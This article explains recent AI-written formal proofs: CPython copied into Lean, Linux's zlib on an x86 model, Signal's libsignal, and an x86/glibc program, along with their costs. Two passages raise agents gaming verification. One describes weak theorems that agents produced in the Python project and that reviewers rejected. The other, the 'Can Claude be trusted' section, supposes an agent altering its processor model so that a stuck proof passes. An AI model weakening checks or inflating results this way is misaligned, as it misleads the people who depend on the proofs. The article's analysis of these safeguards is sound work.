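Other studies suggest that language models write faulty specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite one in which models wrote specifications for Verus that left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures. In another study, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that runs on several computers at once. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the paper that introduced Etcd's main algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's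 code. A model could easily make the same mistake with Python, since it has seen many explanations of how Python is supposed to work.

One remedy is for people to review the specification. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which a team agrees on what the software should do, an AI agent writes the code, and Verus checks a proof, so that nobody has to read every line. This is attractive when the intended behaviour can be described briefly. But a specification of Python has a rule for every construct, and a reviewer would have to know CPython extremely well to notice a wrong one.

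Another remedy is to generate the rules instead of writing them by hand. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* points out that when developers translate or optimise a program, "correct" can have one general definition, that the new program behaves like the old one. The company's tool generates such specifications automatically for translations from Rocq to Lean. Rocq is convenient here because its programs already have an exact mathematical meaning. Doing the same for Python would first require a mathematical model of CPython.

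### Copying CPython into Lean

To build such a model, Andrews and Zhang had agents running Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite CPython's functions in Lean, following the original line by line, including its error messages. The agents then ran each copy alongside the real Python on at least 50,000 tricky inputs and treated any disagreement as a mistake in the copy. They proved something about a function only after testing its copy this way. An agent that had not done the work then reviewed the result and tried to break it.

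By 9 November 2026 the reviewers had accepted 4,071 functions. The project contained 613,318 lines of Lean and covered 16% of CPython, though only 10% of the interpreter's core. It had also produced 418 bug reports. Most concern small problems, but about 55 describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

Useful proofs were harder to get than weak ones. In their first attempt, Andrews and Zhang asked the agents to copy every function and prove at least one thing about each. The agents did so, but reviewers later rejected more than half of the functions they examined. One typical theorem was that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes. Reviewers now ask whether a broken version of the function could pass, which is what the planted bugs tested for the Rust interpreter. For the file that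 implements Python's types, they accepted none of the 142 functions in the first round and 135 after five rounds.

Even a strong theorem can be wrong about Python if the Lean copy of Python's code is inaccurate. In the copy of the JSON encoder, requests for memory always succeeded, so the proof was valid for the copy but wrong about the real encoder in a case involving a 16-terabyte string. Andrews and Zhang caught this and several similar errors by also testing the proved statements against real Python. Sometimes they had to withdraw functions that reviewers had already accepted, along with everything that relied on them. A single review reduced the number of accepted functions in the file for Python's enumerations from 34 to 29.

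### Copying the bugs too

A faithful copy also reproduces the original's bugs. One of the functions that the agents copied counts the numbers in a range that runs from lo up to, but not including, hi. For a positive step and lo < hi, CPython calculates

1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step

and rounds the quotient down. From 0 to 9 in steps of 3, this gives 1 + 8/3, which rounds down to 3, for the numbers 0, 3 and 6.

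If CPython's developers had forgotten the −1, the result would be 4, one too many. A line-by-line copy would also give 4, so it would agree with the original on all 50,000 test inputs. If someone used that copy as the specification for a new interpreter, an interpreter with the same bug would pass the proof and a correct one would fail.

Exposing the bug requires a statement that doesn't come from the code, for example that the count equals the number of values lo, lo + step, lo + 2 × step and so on that are below hi. Andrews and Zhang look for such statements, and when one is false, the agents prove it false. Their copies describe what CPython does, and separate theorems describe what it should do. The proof for the Rust interpreter used CPython's behaviour as the standard, so it could not show that CPython was wrong.

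Whether copying a bug is a mistake depends on what the new program is for. *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (Anthropic, 2026) describes replacing the Python service that customers' programs use to reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but checking it was harder. Users often depend on quirks that no test covers, so a replacement that silently corrected an old error might break a customer's program. A complete definition of "correct" is also hard to write. The team therefore used the old service as the reference and had agents track down the differences.

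The same reasoning hardly applies to the roughly 55 serious bugs in CPython, because no one needs a new interpreter that is proved to reproduce their memory corruption. Existing behaviour can supply most of a specification, but someone still has to decide which behaviour to keep.

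## Linux's zlib code checked against the compression standard

OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, a short document from 1996 that defines the zlib format for compressed data. Unlike Python, the format has a complete written definition that doesn't depend on any particular program. Many programs read and write it, including all those that handle PNG images. Like the proof for the Python interpreter, this is a claim of functional correctness, but it concerns code that people already use. The kernel uses zlib to read and write some compressed file systems, for example, so a wrong result could damage someone's files without causing a crash.

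### Eleven bytes

Compressing the three letters "abc" with the usual settings gives eleven bytes. In hexadecimal, where two digits stand for one byte, they are:

78 9C 4B 4C 4A 06 00 02 4D 01 27

The first two bytes are the header. The 8 in 78 names the compression method, called deflate, and the 7 means that the decompressor must remember up to 2<sup>7+8</sup> = 32,768 bytes of its earlier output. The byte 9C records the compression level and whether the data needs a dictionary that both sides agreed on beforehand. Its last five bits serve only to make the whole header, read as one number, a multiple of 31:

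120 × 256 + 156 = 30,876 = 31 × 996

Flipping one bit of the header changes its numeric value by a power of two. No power of two is a multiple of 31, so the new value fails the decompressor's test for divisibility by 31.

The last four bytes are the Adler-32 checksum of the original text, which consists of two sums, A and B. A starts at 1 and increases by the value of each byte. B starts at 0 and increases by the new value of A after each byte. Both sums are taken modulo 65,521, but this text is too short for either to reach that number.

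| Letter | Value | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1 | 0 |
| a | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| b | 98 | 196 | 294 |
| c | 99 | 295 | 589 |

In hexadecimal, 589 is 024D and 295 is 0127. B comes first, so the checksum is 024D0127.

The five bytes in the middle are the compressed data. A separate standard, RFC 1951, defines their format, Deflate. Deflate replaces repeated passages with references to earlier text and uses Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter bit patterns than rare ones. A theorem based only on RFC 1950 would cover six of the eleven bytes, so a useful theorem has to cover both standards.

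Ignoring the agreed dictionaries, one can now define Valid(z, x), meaning that z is a zlib stream for the data x:

- z begins with two bytes that form a multiple of 31 and name the method 8, with a window size that the standard allows
- a deflate encoding of x follows
- z ends with the Adler-32 checksum of x

### Which directions the theorem covers

"The code conforms to the standard" could mean any of these statements, or all of them together:

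Decompression: if Valid(z, x), then decompress(z) = x

Rejection: if no x satisfies Valid(z, x), then decompress(z) reports an error

Compression: for every x, Valid(compress(x), x)

The standard allows many compressed streams for the same data, so the statement about compression does not specify which one the compressor must produce. The standard even allows data to be stored uncompressed, which takes 14 bytes for "abc", so a compressor that never made anything smaller would satisfy the statement.

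OpenNET does not specify which of these Claude proved. Full conformity with RFC 1950 would require all three, because the standard has rules for both compressors and decompressors, including which errors a decompressor must report. Rejecting malformed streams matters most for security, because an attacker can send one. A theorem only about decompressing valid streams would hold whatever the code did with a malformed one.

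The theorem about the zlib implementation in Lean is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. It follows from the statements about compression and decompression but is weaker than the two together. A program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy the theorem but couldn't open PNG images.

Even a proof that the code rejects invalid data would not show that it detects all damage. The texts "bac" and "acb" have the same checksum, 024E0127, so a correct decompressor must accept an error that turns one into the other. The standard is also unclear in places, such as how to handle a Huffman code that leaves some bit patterns without a meaning. zlib rejects most such codes. Whoever formalises the standard has to decide whether that is right, and the easiest choice is to adopt whatever the code does.

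### A checksum that takes a shortcut

Proving that the checksum code matches the standard takes more than proving that it can't crash. The standard defines the checksum using two sums, both reduced to remainders after every byte. Division is slow, so zlib lets the sums grow and divides only once every 5,552 bytes. The result is the same as long as neither sum becomes too large for its register.

B is the larger sum. In the worst case, both sums start at 65,520 and every byte is 255. After n bytes, B has then reached

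65,520(n + 1) + 255n(n + 1)/2

For n = 5,552 this is 4,294,690,200, which just fits in 32 bits, where the largest number is 4,294,967,295. One more byte would make it 4,296,171,735, which would wrap around.

A proof of crash freedom could ignore whether the sum wraps round, because a wrong checksum doesn't make the program use the wrong memory. A proof of functional correctness needs the invariant that the code's sums and the standard's sums always leave the same remainder when divided by 65,521. Wrapping round would break this invariant because the sum would lose 2<sup>32</sup>, which leaves a remainder of 225, so B would be off by 225.

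On 64-bit x86 processors, the kernel keeps these sums in 64 bits, which is far more than they need. But if zlib's programmers had chosen 5,553 instead of 5,552, a 32-bit version would have had a bug that tests with random data would almost never find, because it would appear only when nearly every byte was 255 and the sums had started close to their maximum.

### Why x86 is hard to model

According to accounts of the project, the zlib proof is about x86 machine code, and Claude wrote its own model of the processor. For the 239 crash-freedom theorems, it had used Theorem's model of RISC-V, a far simpler design than x86.

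*The x86isa Books* (2017) describes an x86 model in ACL2, another proof assistant. A step function decodes the next instruction and applies the function that describes that instruction's effect. A run function calls the step function repeatedly.

Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the instruction set. *Verifying x86 Instruction Implementations* (2019) counts around 3,400 instruction variants in one set of formal models. The base 64-bit RISC-V instruction set has about 50 instructions, although most programs also use some extensions.

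Even determining which instruction comes next is complicated. A RISC-V instruction is normally four bytes long, or two in compressed form. An x86 instruction can be from one to 15 bytes long and may begin with prefixes that change the meaning of what follows. The byte 90 on its own does nothing. With F3 in front it becomes PAUSE, which makes the processor wait briefly, and with 47 in front it becomes XCHG, which here swaps two registers. *InSPECtor* (2026), a study that tested an existing description of x86 against real processors, reports that an Intel processor treated the sequence F3 47 90 as PAUSE while an AMD processor treated it as XCHG, so the same three bytes can leave different values in the two machines' registers.

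There is no reason for a compiler to produce that sequence, but other differences affect ordinary code. Most x86 arithmetic instructions also set flags, which are single bits that record facts such as whether the result was zero. Whether a later instruction jumps can depend on these flags. RISC-V has no such flags for integer arithmetic, because its branch instructions compare registers directly. The official definition of x86 leaves certain flags undefined after some instructions, and *InSPECtor* found that these undefined flags caused most of the differences between the Intel and AMD processors. The processors also gave different results for instructions that compute approximate answers.

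For the zlib theorem to hold on both makes of processor, the model must allow an undefined flag to take either value, and the proof must work for both. Copying one processor's behaviour is simpler, but then the theorem covers only that processor. For instance, the theorem Leip announced for a separate x86 model assumes the processor in the team's development machine.

A proof about Linux's zlib code needs only a small part of the x86 instruction set, because kernel code normally avoids floating-point and vector instructions. Vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once, account for a large share of the set.

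### Running Ubuntu on the model

Claude's model reportedly runs the start-up of Ubuntu Linux's user programs, instruction by instruction. A model can be run when its functions are themselves programs. Sohail and Hunt (2025) describe the ACL2 model as both a simulator and a formal model that one can prove theorems about.

Ubuntu's start-up is a demanding test because it runs a lot of code that nobody wrote with the model in mind. If the model calculated one address wrongly, the simulated programs would probably soon crash or behave incorrectly. A wrong flag is easier to miss because the start-up still succeeds if no later instruction uses it. Testers would then miss the error unless they also compared the full state with that of a real processor after each instruction.

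The same accounts credit the work with exposing hundreds of errors in the official reference documents and a few in processors. The number of documentation errors is high but plausible, since Intel's manual has about 5,000 pages. These errors also mean that careful reading alone would not have produced a correct model. *Macaw* (2024), which describes a toolkit for analysing binaries, gives another reason for caution. The toolkit's developers wrote its x86 rules by hand from Intel's manual, and they call this error-prone because people make mistakes when they translate the prose.

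When a model and a processor give different results, the cause may be a misreading of the manual, a mistake in the manual or a fault in the processor. Rereading the passage should show whether it was a misreading. If it wasn't, the testers can try the same instruction on processors of other makes and generations. If these all give the same result, the manual is probably wrong. If only one processor departs from a result that the manual clearly defines, that processor is probably faulty.

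A processor fault can affect very few calculations. Intel's Pentium became notorious in 1994 for dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and getting 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that one in nine billion random divisions gave a wrong result. A test of a million random divisions would have had about a 0.01% chance of exposing the fault.

### Can Claude be trusted to write the model?

It sounds circular for an AI to write the model its own proof depends on, because when a proof gets stuck, changing the model may be the easiest way to continue. For example, if the model let every read from memory succeed, it would no longer show any bugs that read past the end of a buffer. An agent could make such a change without intending to cheat, if it sincerely believed it was correcting a mistake.

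Testing against real hardware addresses much of this worry. Claude can't influence what an Intel processor does, so a comparison can expose a wrong rule whatever caused the error. Models written by people need the same check, as the mistake in Sail's model of RISC-V showed. A well-tested model by Claude would deserve more trust than an untested one by an expert.

However, testing a model has the same weakness as fuzzing a library, since nobody can try all 2<sup>128</sup> pairs of 64-bit numbers that a processor can add. Manufacturers can do better because they have the circuit designs, while outsiders have only the finished chip. *Verifying x86 Instruction Implementations* describes how Centaur Technology, a company that designed x86 processors, used proofs to check its designs against formal models.

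Proving functional correctness tests the model itself much more thoroughly than proving crash freedom does. If the model's rule for addition were wrong, zlib would compute a wrong checksum for "abc" in the model, so the theorem would be false and Claude could not prove it. A false claim about the real code would be provable only if a mistake in the model cancelled out a bug in zlib or in the compiler's translation of it, which is unlikely to happen by accident. A crash-freedom theorem is less likely to expose a mistake in the model, because a program that computes wrong results may still end normally.

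Error conditions missing from the model are therefore more worrying than wrong arithmetic. If the model left out a condition under which the processor stops with an error, zlib's output in the model would still be right, and the theorem could still be provable. Booting Ubuntu would be unlikely to reveal the omission either, because programs that work properly rarely trigger such errors. To find it, the testers would have to run instructions that are supposed to fail and check that they also fail in the model. They could concentrate on the instructions in the zlib code, presumably a small fraction of the 3,400 variants, and a human expert could also review the rules for those.

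### A decompressor written in Lean

In July 2026, three months before Anthropic published its results, Langley described a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer compression format, that he had built in Lean. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so one can prove theorems about a Lean program directly, without a processor model. But the user has to trust Lean's compiler and runtime. The user also has to switch to Langley's new program to benefit from its proofs, whereas Claude's proof is about code that Linux already contains.

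In Lean, a type can include a condition, and a program can't produce a value of that type without a proof that the condition holds. Programmers in other languages can at best write such a condition in a comment. But Langley recalls spending entire days proving quite simple facts, and was curious whether language models could make this style of programming practical.

Part of Zstandard shows why such conditions are useful. Huffman coding has to spend a whole number of bits on each symbol, even when the ideal number is, say, 1.68. Zstandard also has a method called FSE, which gets closer to the ideal on average. The decompressor is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state stands for a symbol, and determines how many bits to read next and what number to add to them to get the next state. In Langley's example there are 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, and the symbol B has five of them:

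| State for B | Bits to read | Number to add | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 to 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 8 to 11 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 12 to 15 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 and 3 |

The last column contains each of the 16 states exactly once, so for any required next state, the compressor has exactly one choice of state for B.

The decompressor needs something weaker for safety, namely that the next state is always in the table. If a state reads k bits and adds b, the largest possible next state is b + 2<sup>k</sup> − 1, so the condition is

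b + 2<sup>k</sup> ≤ 16

For state 8, this is 12 + 4 ≤ 16. If an entry had b = 14 and k = 2, the next state could be 17, and the decompressor would read past the end of the table.

The compressed file contains only the approximate probabilities of the symbols, and the decompressor builds this table from them. An attacker can choose the probabilities, so the condition has to hold for every choice that the decompressor accepts. If the condition were part of the table's type in Lean, the programmer, or a language model, would have to prove this once for the code that builds the table.

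For Zstandard, as for zlib, someone first has to understand the standard. Langley found RFC 8878, which defines the format, quite terse, and read one section half a dozen times before he felt he had a decent grasp of it. An agent could misread the same section and, as with the Python interpreter, prove that a program conforms to the misreading. If the formal specification can run as a program, decompressing existing files with it would soon expose a misreading of any common feature.

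## Signal and an x86 Linux program: machine-code proofs by other groups

On 10 November 2026, 19 days after Anthropic's results, Google DeepMind published theorems about how much an outsider can learn from an encrypted messenger's traffic. For a messenger, this matters more than whether the output matches a standard, as it must for a decompressor, and it is harder to state as a theorem. The theorems are about libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that the messaging app Signal uses for encryption. On 30 October, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 had published a proof about a complete x86 program that uses glibc, the C library on most Linux systems. Both projects worked on machine code and used Lean.

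### What Signal promises

Two people can agree on a secret key even if others read everything they send. In the method that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976, both start from the same public numbers, say 101 and 2. Alice picks a secret number, 7, and sends the remainder of 2<sup>7</sup> after division by 101, which is 27. Bob picks 10 and sends the remainder of 2<sup>10</sup>, which is 14. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret:

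14<sup>7</sup> mod 101 = 27<sup>10</sup> mod 101 = 6

Both get 6, because both have calculated 2<sup>70</sup> mod 101. An eavesdropper sees only 27 and 14 and would have to work out one of the exponents. That is easy here, but ordinary computers can't do it with any known method when the numbers have many hundreds of digits. (Signal uses a variant with elliptic curves, which works with shorter numbers.)

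A large quantum computer could find the secret exponents used in Diffie–Hellman, so someone might record messages today and decrypt them in twenty years. Signal's opening exchange, the PQXDH handshake, therefore combines Diffie–Hellman secrets with another secret sent by a method designed to resist quantum computers. Handshake secrecy means that only Alice and Bob can learn the resulting key.

After the handshake, a procedure called the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys. In simplified form, it uses a function H that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. From the current key k<sub>i</sub> it derives a key m<sub>i</sub> for one message and the next key in the chain, and then deletes k<sub>i</sub>:

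m<sub>i</sub> = H(k<sub>i</sub>, 1)

k<sub>i+1</sub> = H(k<sub>i</sub>, 2)

Suppose a thief copies k<sub>6</sub> from Alice's phone. The thief can't calculate k<sub>5</sub> from it, so the first five messages remain secret, a property called forward secrecy. But the thief can calculate k<sub>7</sub>, k<sub>8</sub> and so on, so the two phones regularly agree on new secrets and mix them into the chain. A thief who no longer has access to the phone doesn't know the new secrets, so later messages are safe again, which is called post-compromise security.

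Authentication means that if Bob's phone accepts a message as Alice's, then Alice's phone sent it and nobody changed it on the way. Bob must have Alice's real public key for this to work, and Signal lets users check their keys by comparing a code.

Checking secrecy, unlike crash freedom, requires comparing two runs. If Alice writes "yes" in one run and "no" in the other, an outsider should see nothing that helps tell the runs apart. A fuzz test can't detect a secrecy failure, because a messenger that attached its secret key to every message would still end normally.

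### Symbolic and computational proofs

Cryptographers have two ways of making such statements exact, and DeepMind used both. In a symbolic proof, messages are formulas. For example, enc(k, m) stands for the message m encrypted with the key k. The attacker controls the network and can read, block, replay and invent messages, but can derive new information only by fixed rules such as this one:

from enc(k, m) and k, the attacker obtains m

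The theorem is that no sequence of these steps produces the secret. Encryption is perfect in this model, since no rule recovers m from enc(k, m) without k. One can represent a quantum computer by adding a rule that recovers Alice's 7 from the 27 she sent. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the proof of handshake secrecy against a future quantum attacker as symbolic.

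Real attackers can also manipulate bits, and a symbolic proof may miss what they achieve that way. Many ciphers encrypt by flipping some of the message's bits, with the key determining which ones. The characters 1 and 9 differ in a single bit, so an attacker who flips that bit in an encrypted "pay 100" turns it into "pay 900" without knowing the key. A symbolic proof covers this attack only if someone thought to include a rule for it. (Signal protects against it by adding an authentication tag, a kind of checksum that nobody can calculate without the key.)

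In a computational proof, messages are strings of bits, and the attacker can be any efficient algorithm. A typical definition of secrecy is a game in which the attacker chooses two messages, the program encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. The theorem then has the form

|Pr(the guess is right) − 1/2| ≤ ε

where ε is a very small number. It can't be zero, because an attacker may guess the key by luck. To prove the inequality, one shows how to turn any attacker who does better into an algorithm that breaks one of the cryptographic building blocks, such as Diffie–Hellman. If the building blocks are secure, no such attacker exists. The proof has to assume that they are, since no amount of reasoning about libsignal's code could establish it.

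The computational model is more realistic, but its proofs are harder because they must track probabilities. EconoTimes reports that DeepMind's computational proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, all against attackers with ordinary computers. It says that protection against quantum computers has been proved only in the symbolic model, and only for the handshake.

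### How AlphaProof Code works

Signal's code could violate these properties even if the protocol's design is perfect. If libsignal failed to check the authentication tags, every honest message would still arrive and users would notice nothing, but forged messages would arrive too. A proof about the code must also show that the instructions do what the protocol prescribes. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect such protocol-level guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Earlier researchers had verified protocol implementations, such as miTLS for encrypted web connections, but they wrote those programs with the proof in mind.

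The proof is again about a small test program, a command-line harness that sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) reports that the program contains libsignal 0.105.4 and the spqr library, and that the standard Rust compiler compiled it for Linux on 64-bit ARM.

AlphaProof Code, DeepMind's system, starts with a specification, which an agent writes in Lean under human guidance. According to VPNLab.io, researchers and several AI models turned Signal's security goals into formal statements, and people reviewed every one. A model of AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set, then gives the binary an exact meaning. Next, a team of agents searches for proofs without human help, using an AI model called Gemini Carbon. In the last step, which Chaudhuri and colleagues call gatekeeping, the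 system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification.

Kleppmann's argument for AI-written proofs depends on the model being unable to change the statement, and this arrangement meets that condition. DeepMind's agents also had no reason to change the program. Claude, however, could patch a library that crashed, so its project needed penalties and audits for patches.

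The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean in four weeks. These proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, or one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. That is far less to check than the proofs themselves, but still three times the length of seL4's C code. Someone checking 200 lines an hour would need more than three working weeks, and would have to understand both ARM processors and cryptography.

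EconoTimes adds that the agents flagged about 1% of "the codebase" for closer human review, while VPNLab.io interprets this as 1% of the proof. If VPNLab.io is right, people had about 65,000 lines to review, more than twice as many as in the trusted part. People don't need to review a proof's logic because the kernel checks it, so the flagged lines may have contained definitions or assumptions that affect what the theorems mean.

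The proof has an ordinary number of lines per instruction. Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, gives the size of the analysed code as 560 KB. Every AArch64 instruction takes four bytes, so this is at most about 140,000 instructions, with some 46 lines of proof for each. OpenNET's example from Claude's work has 33. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, mention only "over three million lines", which would reduce the figure to about 21. In either case, proving a much stronger property didn't make the proof far longer. This is likely because one can reason about secrecy using a short description of the protocol, while most of the proof covers routine facts about registers and memory.

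### Two old bugs

The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the code they covered. To check that the method could recognise insecure code, the team reintroduced two real, long-fixed Signal bugs into test binaries. The Wired article quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) instead describes the test as running on older versions of Signal. For each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

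A working attack is better evidence of a bug than a failed proof, which may only mean that the agent missed an invariant. One such attack is enough to disprove a statement about all attackers. The symbolic model assumes that encryption is perfect, so the bugs must have been in how the code used encryption.

Two bugs are a small sample, and the team knew beforehand that both binaries were insecure. The test shows that the specification is detailed enough to exclude them, much as the seven planted bugs showed for the Python interpreter's specification. It is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unknown bug.

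Claude's proof attempts exposed hundreds of errors and DeepMind's exposed none, which may be because they examined very different code. Claude worked on 123 libraries, many of them in C or C++, while DeepMind worked on libsignal, a single Rust library that cryptographers have studied closely. According to VPNLab.io, DeepMind's work also built partly on earlier verification of Signal done without AI.

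### What the Signal theorems leave out

The proofs do not cover key generation. The theorems assume good keys, so they would not apply if a phone produced keys that an attacker could guess. From 2006 to 2008, a mistake in Debian's version of OpenSSL left only about 33,000 possible keys of any given type and length, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

The proof also leaves out group chats, the use of one account on several devices, and side channels, which are leaks through such things as timing or power use. A model that describes only what each instruction computes can't express how long it takes. The proof doesn't cover the Signal apps either, and VPNLab.io reports that the researchers expect the results to carry over only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. WhatsApp also uses Signal's protocol, but the proof doesn't cover its software. The choice of processor is realistic,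 since nearly all phones use ARM.

The security properties also do little to establish that the messenger works. A program that refused to send or accept anything would have perfect secrecy and would never accept a forgery. Users would notice this immediately, so it isn't a serious worry in practice.

### A complete program on x86

Most Linux PCs and servers have x86 processors and use glibc, so the theorems about RISC-V and musl are at best indirect evidence about them. Leip presents a machine-checked proof about a whole run of a statically linked x86 program with glibc, which the Zellic and V12 team believes is the first to be published. The project had started six weeks earlier, in mid-September. The team's model covers single-threaded programs that Linux loads at fixed addresses. The proof follows one such program from the system call that starts it, through glibc's setup, memory allocation,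 input and output, to the system call that ends it.

The text-comparing function strcmp shows why glibc makes this difficult. musl's version has 14 instructions and compares one byte at a time, so an invariant like the one for the five-instruction loop is nearly enough. glibc's version has 316 instructions, can return at 12 places, and uses AVX-512 vector instructions to compare many bytes at once. Claude could mostly leave such instructions out of its own x86 model for the kernel's zlib code.

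Comparing many bytes at once is faster, but it means that the code may read past the end of a short text. Usually this is harmless, because Linux grants access to memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, and if one byte of a page is readable, so are the others. A 32-byte load stays within its page if it starts at position 4,064 or earlier, since

4,064 + 32 = 4,096

If it starts at 4,065, its last byte is on the next page, which may not belong to the program. Such code must check the position and treat the end of a page separately. A proof then has to reason about pages as well as the text, and show that the bytes past the end of the text don't affect the answer.

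The team couldn't avoid this function because glibc calls it during start-up, before calling main, where a C program's own code begins.

The theorem is that every run that reaches main ends in a specified way:

for every run r of P: if r reaches main, then r ends as specified

The theorem still holds if a run crashes or gets stuck before main, but it limits what the program may do in such a run, for example what it may print. Anthropic's theorems are stricter here because they require every run to end normally.

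The exception allows for an occasional failed start, which is minor. More seriously, it also allows for a run that gets stuck in the model because the model lacks an instruction or describes it wrongly. The real processor would then continue to main, and the theorem would not restrict what happened there. Running the program in the model until it reached main would rule this out for only one set of starting conditions.

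The theorem also has many assumptions. Some concern the team's own processor, requests for memory and outside interference. Another is that the user has not changed any of glibc's optional settings. Linux places a small library of its own in every program's memory, for tasks such as reading the clock quickly, and the theorem assumes this library is either absent or identical to the one on the test system.

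Some of these assumptions would be easy to remove by repeating the work for another processor. Others, such as the absence of interference, seem unavoidable in any proof about a single program. The result is best seen as a test of whether proofs about x86 and glibc are feasible. Leip says the team aims to build a framework that makes further proofs efficient. If it succeeds, nobody will have to prove glibc's start-up code and strcmp again for each new program.

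### Many programs or one

| | 123 libraries | Signal | x86 program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind | Zellic and V12 |
| Property | Every run ends normally | Forward secrecy, authentication, post-compromise security and handshake secrecy | Every run that reaches main ends as specified |
| Processor | RISC-V | 64-bit ARM | One particular x86 processor |
| Programs | 239 fuzz tests | One harness | One for the proof about full runs |
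| Code | Patched where Claude found bugs | libsignal unmodified | Statically linked with glibc, at fixed addresses |
| Trusted, besides the checker | One general statement, a short test for each theorem, and models of RISC-V and Linux | About 26,000 lines of specifications and ARM model | A statement about the program, a model of x86 and Linux, and the assumptions about the test system |

The last row matters most for anyone who wants to extend these results. If Claude proved crash freedom for another library with a fuzz test, the only new thing to trust would be the test, which may be a page long. DeepMind could reuse its ARM model for another protocol, but cryptographers would first have to define what security means for that protocol and review the definitions. So the main thing needed to prove a deeper property than crash freedom is probably the time of a few specialists.

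The proofs also get longer. Claude's theorems average about 750,000 lines each, based on Smith's figure of 180 million lines, and the Signal proofs are nearly nine times as long. At that length, proofs for 239 programs would total more than 1.5 billion lines. Google told Wired that its approach needs a lot of computing power, and Chaudhuri thinks it is still far from being able to cover all of the world's software, according to VPNLab.io.

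Proving more than crash freedom isn't always worth the effort. A JSON parser holds no secrets, and the worst an attacker can usually do with it is corrupt memory, so crash freedom removes most of the danger. For Signal, crash freedom alone would leave out nearly everything its users care about. But a secrecy theorem doesn't automatically include crash freedom. If a strange message made Signal crash, the sender might learn nothing, but the user would still be unable to read messages, so it would make sense to prove crash freedom for libsignal as well.

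Proofs about cryptographic algorithms can combine some breadth with some depth, because published standards define exactly what each algorithm must compute. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library written entirely by language models, was announced on 28 November. It includes every algorithm that a popular Python cryptography package uses, as machine code in a hand-optimised style for six instruction sets, including x86, ARM and RISC-V. For each version, a Lean proof shows that the code meets the algorithm's specification and runs in constant time, meaning that its timing doesn't depend on secret data. The Signal proofs don't cover timing. But a messenger can still be insecure if it uses a correct encryption algorithm with the wrong key, and developers must switch to the new library to benefit from its proofs.

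## OpenSSL and the Nix packages: what the proofs cost

According to accounts of the project, Claude wrote about a billion lines of Rocq for the 123 libraries, and about 180 million of them are in the finished proofs. This is why Keles mentions a billion lines while Smith and OpenNET give 180 million. More than half of the lines came from programs that Claude wrote to generate Rocq.

Line counts are a poor measure of effort. If Claude writes a 500-line tool that prints a 20-line lemma for each of the 18,000 instructions in a binary, the proof grows by 360,000 lines, but Claude has written only 500. A good tactic, by contrast, can shorten a proof by replacing ten commands with one, without reducing the amount of checking. People also have a stronger motive than Claude to keep proofs short, since they type every line themselves. This may be one reason CompCert's proofs are only eight times as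 long as the compiler.

Some of the 820 million lines that Claude discarded may have been correct when Claude wrote them. When Claude patches a library, the compiler produces a new binary with different addresses, and lines that mention the old addresses become useless.

Tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes, are a better measure of cost because they have a price and include the reasoning and the failed attempts.

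### Fermat's Last Theorem

The best-documented comparison is the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote the Lean proof in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

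The agents used about 460 tokens for each finished line and about 200,000 for each theorem. If a line of Lean is 20 tokens long, the finished text is only about 4% of what the agents wrote. Most of the rest must have been reasoning and failed attempts.

The proofs about the libraries are 14 times as long as the Fermat proof, but they are not 14 times as difficult. Wiles's proof is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of earlier mathematics, much of which the agents had to formalise first. The library proofs consist mostly of routine facts about registers and memory. If Claude had still spent 460 tokens per line, an average proof of 750,000 lines would have taken about 350 million output tokens. The real number is probably much lower, since tools generated more than half the lines.

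### From tokens to dollars

Anthropic charges separately for what a model writes and what it reads. An agent rereads its whole context at every step, including the statement to be proved, its plans and the checker's latest output. Most of this text is unchanged from the previous step, so Anthropic caches it and charges much less for reading it again. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5*, gives the prices of three models and notes that cache reads make up most of the cost of agents' work.

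The last row of the table applies these prices to an invented task. An agent takes 1,000 steps, writes 1,000 tokens at each step and rereads 200,000 on average. That makes one million output tokens and 200 million cache reads. (The sum leaves out the smaller charge for adding new text to the cache.)

| | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million output tokens | $20 | $25 | $50 |
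| One million tokens of cache reads | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| The invented task | $60 | $125 | $100 |

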